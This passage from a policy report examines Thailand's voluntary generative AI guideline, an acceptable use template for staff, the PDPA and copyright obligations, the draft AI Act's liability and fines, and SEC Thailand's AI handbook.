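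Many employers also seem unprepared. Bangkokbiznews' *'Autonomous AI' กดดันธุรกิจ เผชิญโจทย์ใหญ่ 'กฎหมาย–ธรรมาภิบาล'* (2026) reports an international survey in which more than 83% of organizations still relied on traditional controls as they adopted agents, and only 26% were ready for the change. The article is tagged with the name of Sumsub, a company that sells identity checks, so the figures may come from a business that benefits from concern about agents. Still, they are consistent with the view in *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025), from the UN's telecommunications agency, ITU, that the governance of agents was still "in its infancy".

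### Internal accountability and legal liability

The 2024 guideline deals only with internal accountability, which determines who has to check, report and correct something, and who explains a failure to management. It doesn't deal with legal liability, which determines who compensates an injured customer or pays a fine. The guideline tells organizations to define both duties and accountability for consequences, but its examples are all duties. It also says that ignoring the guideline, or following only part of it, doesn't breach the law. It doesn't say that following it protects an organization from a claim.

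The bank advertisement shows how the two can differ. If a marketing employee approves an advertisement that omits the minimum spend, the bank may hold that employee responsible under its own rules, but a misled customer would more naturally complain to the bank, which published it. An internal rule that "the user is responsible" doesn't by itself transfer the bank's legal obligations to the employee. It also doesn't settle whether a manager who allowed 36 seconds per draft should share the blame.

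SEC Thailand similarly says that a firm may have to answer for AI-written investment research as if its own staff had written it. The firm's ability to recover money from the AI supplier would then depend largely on their contract and the applicable law. A company that builds on an outside model would therefore need to agree on recovery terms with the supplier before launch, and decide which of its own employees checks the model's answers.

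## From voluntary advice to workplace policies and binding rules

ETDA states in the executive summary that an organization breaks no law if it ignores the *Generative AI Governance Guideline for Organizations* or adopts only part of it, and that public and private organizations can adapt it as they see fit. Near the end, ETDA calls its advice only a broad framework and tells organizations to analyse the risks of their own situation as well.

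This disclaimer covers only the guideline, not the conduct it discusses. If the bank in ETDA's second case publishes an AI-written advertisement that misstates a card's benefits, Thai consumer law applies as it would if a copywriter had made the mistake, even though ETDA's advice to check the output was voluntary.

The wording of a voluntary text can become binding if a compliance officer copies it into internal rules or a buyer writes it into a contract with a supplier. The obligation then comes from the employer or the contract, not from ETDA.

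### Laws that apply anyway

The Personal Data Protection Act (PDPA) of 2019 is probably the most important law for office use of generative AI. It covers organizations that collect, use or disclose information that identifies a living person, and it has no general exception for AI. Organizations need a legal ground to handle this information, such as the person's consent or a contract with them. Section 26 has stricter rules for sensitive data, including health, religious belief, criminal records and biometric data.

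ETDA's human resources case doesn't mention telling the employees whose appraisals the chatbot disclosed, but the PDPA can require it. An employer that learns of a data breach must generally notify the regulator within 72 hours, unless the breach is unlikely to put anyone's rights at risk. If the risk is high, the employer must also tell the people affected.

The Copyright Act of 1994 gives owners the exclusive right to reproduce and adapt their work. A bank that publishes a close copy of someone else's advertisement could face a claim even if an AI produced the copy. Following ETDA's advice might make a claim less likely, but it isn't a defence.

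Neither act fully covers an employee pasting a supplier's contract into a free chatbot, because the supplier's main complaint would be the loss of secrecy. The contract's own confidentiality clause mainly binds the company here.

### A template for workplace rules

In July 2026 Rajamangala University of Technology Thanyaburi, a Thai public university, posted a template for an acceptable use policy, an organization's internal rules on what staff may and may not do with a technology. The template, called *นโยบายการใช้เทคโนโลยี Generative AI ที่ยอมรับได้*, lists the 2024 guideline as its only reference.

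It is unclear who drafted the template, which has no author's name and blank spaces for the agency, date and signatory. The suggested approvers include a director or secretary-general, so the drafter probably had state agencies in mind. The university posted the template, but that doesn't show that it wrote the text or applies it to its own staff. The template doesn't name any organization that has adopted it.

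The template is much more specific than ETDA's advice:

| Subject | The 2024 guideline | The template |
|---|---|---|
| Human judgement | Match human involvement to the risk | AI may not replace the user's judgement in high-risk decisions, such as legal, medical or financial ones |
| Confidential data | Define which data is suitable for generative AI | No internal or classified information without an approved tool and a senior official's permission |
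| Checking | Users check output before using it | The same, with strict checks of legal, financial and sensitive content |
| Labelling | No advice | State that generative AI assisted with the content, "as appropriate" |
| Training | Train staff according to their duties | At least once every fiscal year, though an agency may change the frequency |
| Non-compliance | Verify that staff follow good practice | Possible disciplinary action, or action under a contractor's contract |

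Besides the rule on high-risk decisions, the template has seven general bans. Staff may not use generative AI to create false or harmful content, disclose confidential information, use personal data without consent, infringe intellectual property or promote discrimination. Nor may they use it for unethical or dishonest purposes, or for anything illegal. The consent rule is stricter than the PDPA, which also allows personal data to be used on other legal grounds. For example, a personnel department that lawfully processes salary data under employment contracts would still need each employee's consent to use that data with generative AI.

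Unlike the 2024 guideline, the template deals directly with the pasted contract. It warns that AI services, especially free ones, may record what users enter and train models on it. It lists contracts among the material to keep out of generative AI, along with passwords, documents marked confidential and information about internal projects. The introduction also mentions AI's limited grasp of the Thai language and culture, a risk ETDA left out.

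The approval rule may be too strict to work. Employees need permission from a senior official, such as the director, each time they use internal information. But the permitted uses include analysing data and drafting memos, which staff can rarely do without internal information. If 200 employees each made one request a day, the director would have 200 to review, and staff would probably stop using the tools or use them without asking. An agency could avoid this by approving certain kinds of documents in advance for use with a particular tool.

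Employees also have to tell their superior why and how they are using AI, and report any errors immediately. The IT department reviews tools and proposes a list to senior management. The sample list includes ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, but doesn't distinguish personal accounts from ones the agency has bought. An agency that copies the list unchanged could appear to approve the free accounts the template warns about.

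### The AIGPC and its self-assessment tools

ETDA is also trying to help organizations put its guidance into practice. At an event in Bangkok on 29 June 2026, its executive director, Chaichana Mitrpant, announced that the AIGC would become the AI Governance Practice Center (AIGPC), according to GovInsider's *Thailand readies mandatory AI rules for public agencies*. He argued that the challenge was now to turn principles into governance that works in different sectors, rather than to develop them.

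Post Today lists four tasks for the AIGPC: developing guidelines and tools, monitoring AI risks and laws, training staff from public and private organizations, and advising organizations that want to set up AI governance. The AIGPC's tools include the AI Readiness Scan, which organizations use to assess their own readiness for AI. ETDA also plans a governance sandbox for supervised trials.

Self-assessment is inexpensive and can help an organization find gaps, such as a chatbot that nobody is responsible for. It is much less useful as evidence for outsiders, because the organization scores itself and may want to score well. The scores would be more convincing if someone else checked a sample of the answers against records.

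### The proposal for state agencies

In June 2026 ETDA also proposed to start enforcing AI governance guidelines in public agencies within months. Chaichana said that, once approved, the voluntary guideline would become a "mandatory framework for all state agencies using AI".

GovInsider doesn't identify the guideline. Chaichana's words fit the 2023 guideline for executives better because it covers all kinds of AI, but ETDA may have meant the 2024 guideline, both, or a new text. It is also unclear who has to approve the proposal and whether it had taken effect by December 2026.

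Making the 2024 guideline mandatory would require changing its wording as well as its status. An auditor can check whether an agency trained its staff this year or keeps a list of approved tools, but would find it much harder to check whether the agency has fostered an ethical culture, one of ETDA's nine measures. Much of the template's wording would be easier to enforce. Private companies could still ignore the guideline unless another rule or a contract required them to follow it.

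### The draft AI Act

The draft AI Act would go further by also covering private companies. Progress has been slow. *An intelligent approach to AI governance* (Leesa-Nguansuk, 2025) reports that Thailand had studied foreign models since 2022 and produced two draft laws. In 2025, ETDA held a public hearing on draft principles and planned to submit them to the cabinet by the end of July. A year later, it was consulting on a new draft.

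Accounts differ on when ETDA released the new draft. Tilleke & Gibbins' *Thailand Releases New Draft Artificial Intelligence Act* (2026) gives 2 July, while Baker McKenzie (2026) gives 9 July. Tun-atiruj (2026) described the draft on 7 July in *Thailand draft AI bill blends EU-inspired framework with Thai regulatory approach*, so 9 July is probably when the formal consultation began.

The draft prohibits some AI systems, such as those that use subliminal techniques to manipulate people. High-risk systems are those that a royal decree designates as affecting areas such as national security, health, energy or transport. Organizations that deploy them would have to manage risks, assign capable people to oversee the systems, follow the provider's instructions, keep logs for at least six months and report unforeseen risks. Another decree could require organizations to notify the regulator, register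 or get a licence before they deploy certain systems.

Most of these duties probably wouldn't apply to the two cases in the 2024 guideline. Neither a chatbot that answers questions about dental cover nor a credit card advertisement obviously affects any of the high-risk areas. Baker McKenzie lists chatbots and generative AI among the systems with transparency obligations, so the employer might have to tell staff that they are talking to an AI. The draft would also require people who publish AI-generated content on certain subjects, including elections and the credibility of investments, to disclose its origin. This could affect the fund management company in ETDA's example of a maker.

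The liability rule could have a wider effect. Tilleke & Gibbins describe it as strict, joint liability, so an injured person wouldn't have to prove intent or negligence and could pursue more than one responsible party. The only defences are force majeure, the victim's own conduct and compliance with an official order. Following all of ETDA's voluntary advice would therefore help an organization avoid causing harm, but the organization could still be liable if harm occurred.

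Administrative fines range from 1 million to 5 million baht. The regulator could also ask a court to suspend a service or order a recall. If a provider doesn't comply, the regulator could ask the court to have internet providers block the system. The rules on risk control and serious incidents would start 180 days after publication.

The draft would still leave a role for voluntary practice. It provides for self-regulation and would let the government consider compliance with best practices when it selects companies for investment promotion, giving companies a financial reason to follow guidance without making it compulsory. It is hard to predict how much the law would demand in practice because, as Tun-atiruj notes, it relies heavily on sector regulators and leaves many key duties to later decrees and guidance.

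The draft had not become law by early December 2026, and the cabinet does not appear to have approved it. The consultation ended on 14 August, according to Digital Policy Alert. On 20 October the cabinet reviewed 39 bills it had already approved, according to Bangkokbiznews' *ครม.รับทราบสถานะ ‘ร่างกฎหมาย‘ 39 ฉบับ ดันผ่านสภาแก้ปัญหาเศรษฐกิจ* (2026). The article names all seven that had yet to reach the House of Representatives or the Senate, and the AI bill isn't one of them. It names only some of the other 32, so the AI bill could be among those, but a bill whose consultation ended in mid-August is unlikely to have reached parliament by October. On 18 November Post Today reported that ETDA was still pushing for the law.

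### The securities regulator's handbook

Financial firms have more detailed guidance. SEC Thailand published an AI framework in December 2023 and revised it in August 2026. The regulator calls it a handbook to help firms recognize risks and use AI appropriately, so it doesn't seem to bind firms by itself. However, SEC Thailand warns that those who use AI without enough regard for its risks may be liable under existing or future laws.

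The handbook probably has more influence than ETDA's guideline because the regulator that published it supervises the firms that read it. One appendix has sample questions to help firms prepare for discussions with the regulator. A broker could lawfully choose another method, but would be wise to be ready to justify that choice when the regulator asks.

It also includes several tools that the 2024 guideline lacks, such as an example risk-scoring scale, a 12-step impact assessment, and forms for reporting incidents and assessing suppliers. Two worked examples, a short assessment for a document-summarizing tool and a much longer one for automated trading support, show how the effort can vary with the risk. For internal uses of AI, SEC Thailand identifies leaks of confidential information as the most important risk, including leaks from staff entering internal data into public models.

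### Uptake and the case for a law

The number of organizations that follow the 2024 guideline seems to be unknown. ETDA's published targets are for training. Starting with 40 trainers, it hopes to train 3,000 executives by 2027. It has also trained 100 secondary school teachers in AI ethics and simplified its generative AI guidance for them, after a student used AI to manipulate a classmate's image. These figures measure ETDA's activity and don't show whether any executives changed their organizations' policies after the training.

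The other evidence is indirect. The template shows that at least one drafter used the guideline. Post Today reports that more than 88% of organizations worldwide are adopting AI and only 8% have full AI governance, but it gives no source for the figures, and they aren't specific to Thailand. ETDA's 2024 survey found low take-up of the national ethics principles before the guideline came out. That doesn't measure the guideline's effect, but it suggests that voluntary principles alone had not been enough.

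Chaichana argues for flexible guidance by comparing AI governance to Thai massage, which a therapist adapts to each person. He says a single framework can't suit all organizations because they face different risks. This is a good argument against giving a marketing team with a Copilot subscription the same duties as a company that trains a model. It is a weaker argument against a few shared duties, such as naming someone responsible for each system. Chaichana himself wants a mandatory framework for state agencies.

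Pachara Naripthaphan takes a similar position on legislation in Post Today's *พชร เสนอ 4 ทางกำกับ AI* (2026). He says Thailand should have a framework for AI but needn't rush into strict legislation. He would use existing laws for immediate problems, set different standards for different levels of risk and update the rules as the technology changes.

One advantage of guidance is speed. ETDA published the 2024 guideline about six months after the NIST draft it drew on, while the AI bill is more than a year behind the schedule ETDA gave in 2025. But an agency still has to act quickly, and SEC Thailand has moved faster than ETDA on AI agents.

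Sak Segkhoonthod, an ETDA adviser and the guideline's first-listed author, told Leesa-Nguansuk in June 2025 that Thailand had so far relied on soft law, meaning guidelines without legal force, and needed an AI law to deal with the technology's effects efficiently. His view carries some weight because he helped write the voluntary advice, though he also works for the agency promoting the bill.

The disagreement between Pachara and Segkhoonthod depends largely on how much existing law covers. The PDPA gives an employee a good basis for complaint if a chatbot discloses their appraisal. It is less clear which law would help a student whose teacher can't explain a mark an AI gave, or an employee who plans their parental leave around a benefit the chatbot invented.
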